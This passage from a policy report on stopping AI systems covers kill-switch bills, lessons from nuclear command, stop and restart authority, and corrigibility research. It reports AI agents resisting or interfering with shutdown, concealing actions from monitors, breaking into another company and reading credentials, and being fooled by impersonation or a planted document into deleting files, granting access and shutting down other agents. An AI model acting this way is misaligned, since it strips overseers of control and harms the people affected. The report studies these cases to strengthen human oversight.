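American state laws concentrate on reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours, but neither law gives that authority the power to interrupt the model. California's AI Transparency Act requires a limited stop. If a customer alters a licensed AI system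 so that it can no longer label its output, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

Company policies do not fill these gaps. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying development or withholding a release, but not for halting a model already in use. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, has no provision for halting one either.

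### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The sponsor's text, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. The bill would apply to a company that offered such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, so it could widen or narrow them without a new law.

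The department would act through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have 90 days to write rules. The rules would require each company to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a term that recalls the scheme of O'Brien and colleagues. The framework includes throttling, disabling a capability, suspension, shutdown and switching to a backup or earlier version. The department could decide not to require it.

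An emergency order would depend on a "covered incident", which must occur outside red-teaming (simulated attacks in a controlled environment) or other structured testing. Any of these would qualify:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
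- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to order a stop after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the decision. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through audits or inspections, and the secretary would report to Congress on the decision and the measures ordered.

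A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Breaking the general rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company at the bill's revenue threshold would lose a year's income from the system in 25 days. But a company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so paying while it fought the order might be cheaper than complying. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue for a court order, which would be harder to ignore.

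The triggers are uneven. Economic damage has to reach $100 million, but concealment counts even if it causes no damage, so a coding agent that hid a failed test from a monitoring program could meet the definition. The secretary can act only once an incident "has occurred", so a serious threat that does not yet fit any of the definitions would not be enough. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long if the government is supposed to help stop it.

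The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which preceded it by less than two weeks. The news agency Anadolu pointed out that the break-in began in a test, and the bill generally excludes tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the agents used a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill concerns systems that companies offer to others. The government could reply that a test is no longer in a "controlled environment" once its agents attack another company, and that the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that ends the exemption when a system leaves its test environment.

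The June order would probably fall outside the bill too. A user getting round a model's safeguards is neither concealment by the model nor loss of control, and nobody had shown that it caused deaths or damage. But the bill would not prevent a future government from using export controls again, so companies could face the old unpublished procedure as well as the new one.

### Rival bills and the position in late 2026

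The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give stopping authority to a different department. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could therefore act before any harm occurred, including on models still in development. Saxena explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that the bill would also require developers to write risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent review.

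As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. An outline that Trahan issued on 19 November would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Lieu also wants federal standards to be a minimum that states can exceed.

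On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled legislation that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Under a permanent ban, officials would no longer decide whether to stop a superintelligent system, but someone would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent.

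None of these American bills had become law by late November 2026. Lieu hoped to pass his before the end of the current Congress, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November.

| Measure | Who may order or carry out a stop | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Deployer and the people overseeing the system | Law, but not yet applicable |
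| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission, for general-purpose models | Law |
| Korea's older framework act | Any central government agency | Law |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers, providers and state agencies | Law |
| China's 2023 and 2026 measures | Providers and regulators, for services | Law |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Provider, by revoking a customer's licence | Law |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Existing power, used in June 2026; legal basis not stated |
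| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Bill in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Bill |
| Superintelligence ban | Congress, through a permanent prohibition | Proposed |

### The dispute over a government stop

In support of his bill, Lieu argues that AI systems have moved from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs a clear process for shutting down one that goes wrong. Moran presents the bill as compatible with continued AI development. The June order strengthens their argument in one respect, because it showed that the government will stop a model even without a specific law for doing so. A statute could at least name the official responsible and require reasons for a stop.

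Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, thinks giving the government power to stop AI systems is more dangerous than withholding it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he warns that any government switch over an information technology is extremely dangerous if officials abuse it, and raises concerns about free speech. A chatbot answers questions about elections and public officials, so an official could present an attempt to silence it as a safety measure. *Reason* compares the bill with a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because people feared for free speech and did not want a single point of failure.

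The bill's definitions offer some protection, since the secretary can act only if there is a covered incident, not merely because a chatbot criticizes the president. But small acts of concealment may be common among capable agents. A secretary who wanted to punish one company could cite such an incident at that company and ignore the same conduct at its rivals.

Thierer also predicts a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. This is plausible, but many firms now have no public commitment to halt a running model, so even a low minimum would be an improvement for them. The bill is weak here because it requires a capability but does not expressly require companies to test it before an emergency, so a company could satisfy an inspector with a procedure that would fail in a real incident.

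*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger AI kill switches, what they would shut off and when their use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act answers the first question by naming one secretary, but it is much less clear on the other two. "Shut down such technology" could mean closing a public service, stopping every internal copy or halting the customers' programs that call the model. These have different owners, and shutting down each would have different consequences.

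If the law names one secretary, a single badly advised or badly motivated person can order a stop. Congress could require a second official from another department to agree. As with chip licences that need several signatures, this would make misuse harder but an urgent stop easier to block. To reduce the risk of blocking, the law could let one official order a stop for a day or two and require a second to agree to anything longer.

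### How far legal safeguards help

The bill provides for judicial review, the most familiar protection. A judge can reject an order whose stated reasons do not fit the evidence, and officials who expect to face a judge have a reason to keep better records. But a court may take weeks to decide, and Fable was back within 19 days. In such a case, the company would probably have lost the customers or satisfied the government before it got a ruling.

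The American ban on deepwater oil drilling in 2010 shows another limit. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the "blanket moratorium" because it treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department then replaced the order with another that had the same effect. An appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt, because the earlier ruling covered only the first order. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The companies had won in court but could not recover what the halt had cost them.

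An expiry date ends an order without the company having to win a case. Under the US Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order when going to court is impracticable, but the order lasts at most 60 days. Perez proposes a similar limit for AI, under which each order would lapse after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. Each order would also give its reasons and state the conditions for resuming operation. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders, so one could stay in force because nobody wanted to take responsibility for lifting it.

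If a system that is actively resisting control does nothing suspicious during a stop, officials may struggle to renew the order before it expires, even though nobody has established that the system is safe. The law can deal with this by separating the government's order from the company's duty. When the order lapses, the company may decide whether to restart the system, but it must complete its safety checks first. Expiry also does little against political misuse in the first few days, since an order that takes a chatbot offline for the week before an election does its damage before it lapses.

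A least-restrictive-measure rule would require the government to choose the mildest measure that is likely to work. The bill is looser, requiring only that the measure be proportionate to the seriousness of the incident, even if a milder one would work. Under the stricter rule, officials in June would have had to explain why a new filter or the removal of a few functions was not enough.

The June order also shows how hard this rule is to apply, because it was written to cover only foreign nationals but affected everyone. Before issuing an order, officials therefore have to ask the company what it would switch off, which takes only minutes if the company has an inventory of its stopping points. The rule must also let officials skip rungs in the same circumstances as a company's own staff.

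These safeguards would make a government stop shorter, narrower and easier to challenge. They would have considerably improved the June order, which had no published reasons or published end date. They do much less about vague triggers, because a judge reviewing an order applies the definition Congress wrote. It would be better to rewrite the triggers, for example by limiting the concealment trigger to cases that create a credible risk of serious harm. The remedy for false assurance is to make companies rehearse a stop and let outsiders watch.

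### Orders across borders

The June order came from Washington but cut off Fable users in every country. A foreign hospital or bank that relied on the model had no part in the decision and no obvious way to appeal. Other governments may respond by requiring local fallbacks or preferring models that another state cannot switch off. Thierer raises the converse problem that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so American restrictions could put American developers at a disadvantage without stopping a dangerous model abroad.

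States can usually keep a foreign AI service out of their own territory. China's 2023 measures provide for technical steps against services from outside the mainland that break Chinese rules, and the European Commission can require a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market. Such measures protect local users but leave the system running elsewhere. The Boeing groundings were more effective because aircraft need airports, and each country controls its own. But an AI agent can attack a country's computers even if it was never offered for sale there.

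When no state can compel everyone involved, responders have to rely on cooperation. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008. The group had no power over its members, and a participant later explained that anyone it tried to force would have quit. Perez doubts that such voluntary cooperation would be reliable for AI, given how divided governments are. Even within one country, no existing law requires the firms that share an AI deployment to help one another stop it.

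The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher wrote their paper on avoiding extinction, proposes an international off switch. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper describes this as the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI systems and projects anywhere in the world, and to verify that nobody is secretly continuing them. Governments would monitor and restrict advanced chips, limit the publication of methods that make superintelligence cheaper to build, and steer key researchers towards safer work.

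Governments could use the switch in stages. A disaster that they recognised as a warning might lead to a short pause, either in the United States alone or internationally. The pause would give them time to agree on a long moratorium on the most advanced development, during which work on narrower systems, such as those for medical research, could continue. MIRI adds that a warning may never come, so governments might have to act without one. It wants them to start building the switch now, since building it could take years and does not require them to agree that a halt is needed.

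MIRI compares this plan with three alternatives and rejects them all:

- In a US national project, the government would race to build superintelligence first. MIRI expects a high risk of losing control of it, and of war with states that feel threatened.
- Under light-touch regulation, companies would make most of the decisions. Dangerous models would spread more easily, and nothing would address loss of control.
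- Under a threat of sabotage, states would deter one another from building advanced AI with cyberattacks or even attacks on data centres. They would need to detect dangerous projects in time, and a mistake could start a war.

This ranking depends on MIRI's belief that superintelligence built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely will give more weight to the dangers of the switch, which would give very few people unusual power over technology. MIRI accepts that such power could help entrench an authoritarian order, but considers the risk relatively low if states build the switch together before one of them gains a decisive lead.

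MIRI's summary does not specify who would decide to use the switch or how they would vote. If every major power had to agree, any one of them could protect its own AI projects by refusing. If a majority were enough, states could vote to stop a rival's projects while continuing their own, so the rival would have little reason to join. Governments have limited time to settle this because MIRI's plan relies heavily on controlling chips while few companies can make them, and MIRI expects control to become much harder if production spreads.

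## How AI override differs from nuclear command

Proposals for controlling AI often borrow from the United States' eighty years of keeping nuclear weapons under civilian authority. Nuclear command has well-developed ways to prove that an order is genuine and to prevent one officer from acting alone. But it mainly controls when weapons may be used, while an AI override has to stop a system that is already running.

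### Civilian custody and sole authority

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, traces this authority to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. When the army's chief of staff learned that a third bomb would be ready in about a week, he replied that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. President Truman had told his cabinet that he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people.

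The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians whom the president appointed. The armed forces could get a bomb only if the president directed the commission to hand it over. Custody mattered because the early bombs had no locks, so anyone who held one could detonate it. Truman said in July 1948 that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The National Security Council made presidential authority formal policy that September.

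Civilian custody was practical while the United States had few bombs (nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947). As the Soviet arsenal grew, presidents moved weapons to the armed forces and gave some commanders permission in advance to use them, a practice called predelegation. In 1956 President Eisenhower let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. In 1959 he let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Until 1968, standing orders provided for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack.

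President Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to revise those orders, and he did. The last formal predelegation appears to have ended in 1992. Robert Kehler, a former commander of US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually came to think the risks outweighed the benefits.

In 1945, Truman wanted sole authority over nuclear weapons to prevent their further use, whereas its defenders today argue that a single person can respond quickly to an attack. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, reformers now worry less about an unauthorised launch than about an unwise first strike.

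### From warning to launch

If another country fired missiles at the United States, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the missile engines, and ground radars can pick up the missiles about ten minutes after launch. The two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, so the same fault is unlikely to affect both.
2. Officers connect the president to a conference with military and civilian advisers. The president can choose a prepared strike, ask for a new one or wait.
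3. The president reads out a code from a plastic card, known as the biscuit, to prove his identity. This code does not unlock any weapon.
4. The Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and codes to authenticate the order and unlock the missiles.
5. Launch crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message.
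6. In each land-based crew, two officers turn their keys at the same moment, which counts as one vote. Two votes from separate crews launch the missiles. On a submarine, a launch reportedly requires four officers.

Land-based missiles can launch within two minutes of the order, and submarines can launch theirs in about 15. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch. The Congressional Research Service estimates that missiles from Russia would arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from a nearby submarine in half that time. Detection and launch use up some of that time, so the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

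The president does not need anyone's agreement to order a nuclear launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but authentication proves only who sent an order, not that it is lawful or sensible. The crews in underground bunkers know almost nothing about why an order was given. Senior officers at the command centre know more, and Kehler expects they would question a launch order that came without any crisis.

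In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was so worried about President Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to check any launch order with him or the secretary of state. Knight-Boyle points out that the officers were not obliged to do so.

### Locks and the two-person rule

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. According to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, the service calls the first requirement "positive control", meaning the ability to launch whatever the obstacles, and the second "nuclear surety", meaning the prevention of any launch the president has not ordered. These requirements conflict because every extra lock or approval could also block a genuine order.

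The voting system for Minuteman, the land-based missile, balances the risk of an unauthorised launch against the risk that an authorised one fails. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews, and any two can launch. One rogue crew therefore cannot launch alone, and four crews would have to refuse to block an authorised launch. If the crews are out of action, an aircraft can launch the missiles by radio.

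The two-person rule requires two qualified people to be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon or its controls, so that each can watch the other. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps the weapon unusable until someone enters the right code, so a thief or disloyal officer who has the weapon but not the code cannot use it. President Kennedy ordered these locks in June 1962 for American weapons in NATO countries, where allied aircraft carried American bombs under light guard.

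A code lock doesn't work if everyone knows the code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the code that enabled the missiles was 00000000. When the House Armed Services Committee asked whether this was true, the Air Force replied that eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

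Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual states that the code switches are normally set to eight zeros, and its launch checklist has no step for entering a different code. A 1978 checklist includes that step. Blair also quotes a 1977 official history, which records a project to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres and send it with the launch order instead.

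These documents support Blair's account, although they don't directly record which code the crews would have used in a war. More importantly, the official history shows that before the change, the crews already had whatever code they needed, so the lock could not have stopped them from launching without authority.

Blair says the Air Force made the change to save money. Using fewer crews meant letting one officer sleep on duty, so the Air Force needed a technical safeguard to make up for relaxing the two-person rule. Officers did not always follow even the relaxed rule. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reported that in 2013, officers at two bases deliberately left the blast door of a launch centre open while a crew member slept.

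### From one war plan to limited options

The first unified American nuclear war plan, which took effect in 1961, was close to all or nothing. Its full version would have sent more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The plan had no practical way to spare China if China was not in the war. Kennedy's administration added some options, but they were still enormous attacks.

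In January 1974 President Nixon ordered planners to prepare limited nuclear options, which would let a president use a few weapons against selected targets and hold back the rest, in the hope that the enemy would stop. Critics feared that smaller options would make nuclear war easier to start, and nobody knew whether an enemy under attack would recognise a strike as limited. The options also had to be simple enough to use in minutes. President Carter found the book of war plans too dense, and officials reduced it to a short menu.

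An AI operator has a similar reason to prepare steps milder than full shutdown. But a limited nuclear strike is meant to influence the enemy, so the enemy has to notice it and understand that worse may follow. The operator's steps restrict its own AI agent and can work even if the agent never notices them.

### False alarms

In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on live American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

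The best-known Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when satellites appeared to detect the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

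Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors might also have judged the warning false if he had passed it to them. It is therefore uncertain whether he prevented a war. His judgement is still a good example of useful human control, because he compared the system's output with things he knew independently.

Like Petrov, OpenAI's staff judged an alarm harmless and did not act on it in June 2026, two weeks before their agents broke into Hugging Face. Inaction leaves a missile in its silo but lets an agent keep running. Someone who is unsure about an alarm should therefore usually refrain from launching a missile but pause an agent.

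Delay also has different effects in nuclear command and AI override. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports one panellist's argument that slow human communication can help to calm a nuclear crisis. When an AI agent is already doing damage, slow communication makes things worse.

Militaries may also use AI to advise on nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but no written statement from their talks recorded the agreement.

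### Comparing warheads and AI services

| | Nuclear weapon | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody gives an order | It stays inert | It keeps running |
| Can people undo the order? | Not after launch | They can lift a pause, at some cost |
| What do the steps act on? | An enemy | The operator's own system |
| Does it have aims? | No | It may act as if it does, including against a stop |
| Can people copy it? | They have to build each warhead | They can copy the weights like any other file |
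| Who owns it? | A state | Usually a company |

Some designs, such as Petrie's licensed chips, try to give AI the same default as a warhead, so that it eventually halts if no authorization arrives. This makes a missed stop less likely but a false stop more likely.

The designers of nuclear locks had to defend them against people, not against the warheads themselves. AI agents can look for codes, and those in the July incident read stored credentials inside OpenAI. If an operator stores an agent's restart code where the agent can read it, the lock is as weak as the one Blair described, and the agent could restart itself without a human accomplice.

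Custody also depends on being able to count what is held. The Atomic Energy Commission could check that it still had its 13 bombs, and the United States can keep track of its nearly 4,000 warheads today. An AI developer can guard its weights in a similar way until someone steals or publishes them. After that, the developer can't tell from the original file how many copies exist.

Participants at the specialists' meeting stressed that states developed nuclear weapons and still control them, while private companies lead AI development. A president can therefore order a nuclear launch but needs a separate legal power to stop a company's model.

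### Many people to stop, few to restart

These differences suggest that an operator should let many people stop an AI system but few people restart it. This is an inference from the comparison, not an established rule. Launching a missile is more like starting or restarting a dangerous AI system than stopping one. The requirement that a weapon never work without authorization therefore applies mainly to restarting. For stopping, it matters more that the control always works when someone needs it.

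A simple calculation illustrates the case for many stoppers. Suppose ten people watch an agent. In a real emergency, each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing and acting in time. When a harmless event looks alarming, each has a 1 per cent chance of ordering a stop by mistake. If they act independently, the results are:

| Who can stop the agent? | Emergencies missed | Harmless events stopped |
|---|---|---|
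| One named person | 50% | 1% |
| Any one of the ten | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| Any two of the ten together | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Relying on one person misses far more emergencies than letting any one member of a group act or requiring two members to act. Requiring two misses about one more emergency in 100 than letting any one act, but prevents about nine false stops for every 100 harmless events. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a missed emergency does compared with a false stop.

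Suppose there are 28 harmless events for every emergency, as in the earlier monitoring example. Letting one person order a stop is then better than requiring two if a stop prevents more than about 260 times as much harm as a false stop causes. In the earlier cost table, a pause would prevent $800 million of harm and cost $1 million, a ratio of 800, so one person should be able to order it. A shutdown would prevent $990 million of harm and cost $50 million, a ratio of about 20, so it should require two people.

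The calculation leaves out the time needed to find a second person. A second approval is useless if it arrives after the insurer's connector has sent every payment. One person should be able to pause the connector immediately, and a second can then approve a wider shutdown.

People also don't act independently. On the escalator near Boston, every rider was allowed to press the stop button, but each left it to somebody else. Giving ten people permission to stop an agent helps only if each knows they are expected to use it.

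The risks are reversed for a restart. Mistakenly approving one exposes people to the original danger again, while mistakenly refusing one usually prolongs an outage. If each reviewer wrongly approves 20 per cent of unsafe restarts, two independent reviewers would both approve only 4 per cent, but two who read the same flawed report would do little better than one.

Sole authority is poorly suited to stopping AI systems. Giving one person sole authority over nuclear weapons restrains their use, as Truman intended. But if only one person may stop an AI system, it keeps running whenever that person is asleep, out of reach or mistaken. Predelegation, which gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, was dangerous because a commander could begin a nuclear war by mistake. An engineer with advance permission to pause an agent can usually do no worse than cause an interruption.

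The inference fails where stopping causes serious or irreversible harm. Cutting a region's electricity to contain an AI could kill people, and restoring the power would not undo those deaths. Because the harm is irreversible, as with a launch, only a few senior people should be able to order such a stop. An AI system defending a network against an attack is another exception, because the attacker would benefit from stopping it. For these systems, many people should be able to raise the alarm, but fewer should be able to stop the system, as on trains between stations.

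### False and malicious stops

If many people can stop a system, an attacker can try to impersonate any of them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on agents that had email accounts, a chat service and control of their own computers. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

One researcher changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent checked his user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes, and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation. There it judged him by his name and tone and accepted him as its owner.

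According to the experiment's summary, the agent complied with his order to shut down, although the published screenshot shows it only beginning to prepare. He also got it to delete its memory and settings files and give him administrative access. This did more damage than a shutdown alone, since an owner can restart an agent but may be unable to recover deleted files. A stop order should therefore never include permission to delete anything or change who is in charge.

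In another test, a researcher exploited the same agent's real mistake of publishing people's names without their consent. He rejected each remedy it offered until it agreed to leave the chat server. The agent said more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it answered whenever somebody new addressed it because it could not halt itself. Its owner reversed the decision with one message. Operators need to check whether the program is still running even after an agent agrees to stop.

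Agents can also pass on a malicious stop command. A researcher persuaded an agent to follow rules in an online document that he could still edit. He later added instructions for a "security test day", and the agent tried to shut down other agents. If agents had the authority to stop one another, an attacker who deceived one could use it to stop the rest.

These experiments show that such attacks can work, but not how often. The researchers chose what to try, and all three cases involved one agent, running on a model from early 2026. A newer model might be harder to fool, but the operator still has little reason to leave this decision to the agent, because a separate program can check a digital signature without judging a stranger's tone.

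The experiments also show a weakness in making restarts harder than stops. If an attacker can stop a service in one second with a forged order and the owner needs eight hours to approve a restart, each forgery causes an eight-hour outage. An operator can reduce the damage by keeping people who can approve a restart on call and having a fallback ready. If investigators establish that the order was forged and the agent was behaving normally, the two approvers can authorise a restart quickly. They should still check that the attacker did not change anything while the agent was stopped.

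An unverified warning can still be true. A stranger who reports that an agent is attacking their network may have no credentials from its operator, as Hugging Face had none from OpenAI. The operator could pause the agent for a few minutes while someone checks the report. It could allow each source one such pause and require evidence for any more, so that repeated false reports don't keep the agent offline.

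Authentication does not help against an employee who has valid credentials and wants to cause trouble. Requiring a second person to approve expensive stops and recording who ordered each stop both limit the damage.

### What carries over from nuclear command

Authentication carries over well from nuclear command to AI override. Nuclear command checks the president's identity and then separately checks the message that reaches the crews. An AI operator can do the same by giving each authorised person a physical security key and having the stop service check a digital signature on every order. The signed order should state which system to stop, how far to stop it and when the order was issued, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

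People lose credentials, so the operator needs spares. President Clinton reportedly lost his nuclear codes for months. After President Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his code card, and the FBI recovered it from the rubbish. The operator should also regularly ask each holder to show that their key still works.

Someone who receives an authenticated order to launch nuclear weapons has good reason to question it before obeying. If the authenticated order is to pause an AI system, the engineer who receives it should normally carry it out first and ask questions afterwards, because a pause can be lifted. The engineer should question an order to restart the system before carrying it out.

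Two-person approval is most useful for restarts, expensive stops and changes to the list of people who may order either. The approvers should have separate credentials and some independent information, or the second approval becomes a formality. The Air Force also checks the reliability of everyone with access to nuclear weapons. A company could reasonably screen its restart approvers more strictly than the larger group that can order a pause.

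AI operators can also adopt the nuclear practice of regular drills. According to Wiese, missile crews train every month on emergency orders, the weapon system and the codes, with three days for each. They have never launched a nuclear weapon in war, so they depend on simulators. An AI operator can instead practise by stopping a real copy of its system, although this does not reproduce the pressure of an emergency.

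Nuclear command can send the same order through several channels. If the command centre at the Pentagon or the command's headquarters in Nebraska is destroyed, aircraft can take over. An AI operator likewise needs another way to send a stop order if its usual network fails or the agent compromises it. Each extra channel needs its own authentication, or an attacker will choose the weakest. Minuteman's launch equipment is largely separate from outside computer networks, and a backup channel for stopping an agent should also be out of the agent's reach.

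The insurer could let any of ten trained employees pause the claims agent with a security key, but require two of them for a full shutdown, which would also block every claims payment. A restart would need both the engineering manager and the finance manager, or their deputies. If the main network failed, an employee could phone the cloud company, which would call back on a number agreed in advance before stopping anything.

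## Designing a system that accepts being stopped

The controls described so far act on an agent from outside, and they are more likely to work if the agent does not try to defeat them. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. Since 2015, researchers have proposed several ways to build it in. Most of the proposals are mathematical, and each depends on assumptions about how the system makes decisions.

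### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off switch helps it succeed. To work this out, the machine needs only a goal and enough intelligence to see what could get in the way, not a fear of death. Retraining creates the same problem, because an agent given new goals no longer pursues its old ones.

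In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals at once. If it also values what people want, resisting them may hinder its goals more than it helps them. Whether it resists then depends on what its goals are and how much weight it gives each one, which the coffee argument leaves open.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a more formal argument. Training fixes how an agent values the situations it has met, but the paper assumes that it leaves open how the agent values new ones. For any set of values that favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the value of being shut down with that of a state the agent can keep returning to gives a set that favours staying on. If there are *n* such states, there are *n* sets of values against shutdown for every one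 in favour. With nine such states, 90 per cent of the possible agents would avoid shutdown.

This result requires every set of values that fits the training to be equally likely. Thorstad finds that implausible, because trained systems carry lessons over to new cases. Someone who has learnt not to steal will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one.

Some frontier models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophic risk because the tests he reviewed involved no serious harm and the instructions were not always clear. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. Operators can therefore improve compliance by writing clearer stop orders, but in an emergency they may not have time to explain how to comply.

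*ShutdownMod* (2026) makes such tests more realistic by inserting a stop request into recordings of agents doing ordinary work. It covers six kinds of interruption and gives the agent a way to verify the request. Agents that did not comply gave reasons such as the importance of the task and doubts about whether the person had the authority to stop them. Such doubts are sometimes justified, since an attacker can forge a stop request.

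### Corrigibility and the failure of indifference

Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). In their account, a corrigible agent has to do four things:

- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- avoid manipulating or deceiving them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

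An approach called utility indifference compensates the agent for being shut down. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 2. The designer adds 8 to the value of shutting down whenever someone has pressed the shutdown button. Both outcomes are then worth 10, so the agent has no reason to prevent the press or to cause it.

The compensation has to be exact. If the designer adds 7, the agent gains 1 by preventing the press, and if the designer adds 9, the agent gains 1 by causing the press. The right amount also changes whenever the agent's prospects change, for example when it finds a better way to do the task. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes this balancing as close to impossible.

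A designer could have the agent calculate the compensation itself, so that it never has a preference about whether anyone presses the button. But even a perfectly indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. It will not spend effort repairing a broken button or making sure that a program it writes obeys one, so it still fails the third and fourth criteria.

### Learning from interruptions

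A system can also learn to avoid interruption without its designers intending it. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person sends the robot back in empty-handed as soon as it goes out. Going out therefore earns an average of 5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The designers want it to keep going out, because the person interrupts it to keep it out of the rain, not because fetching boxes is the wrong task. Orseau and Armstrong used a similar example in their 2016 paper on safe interruptibility.

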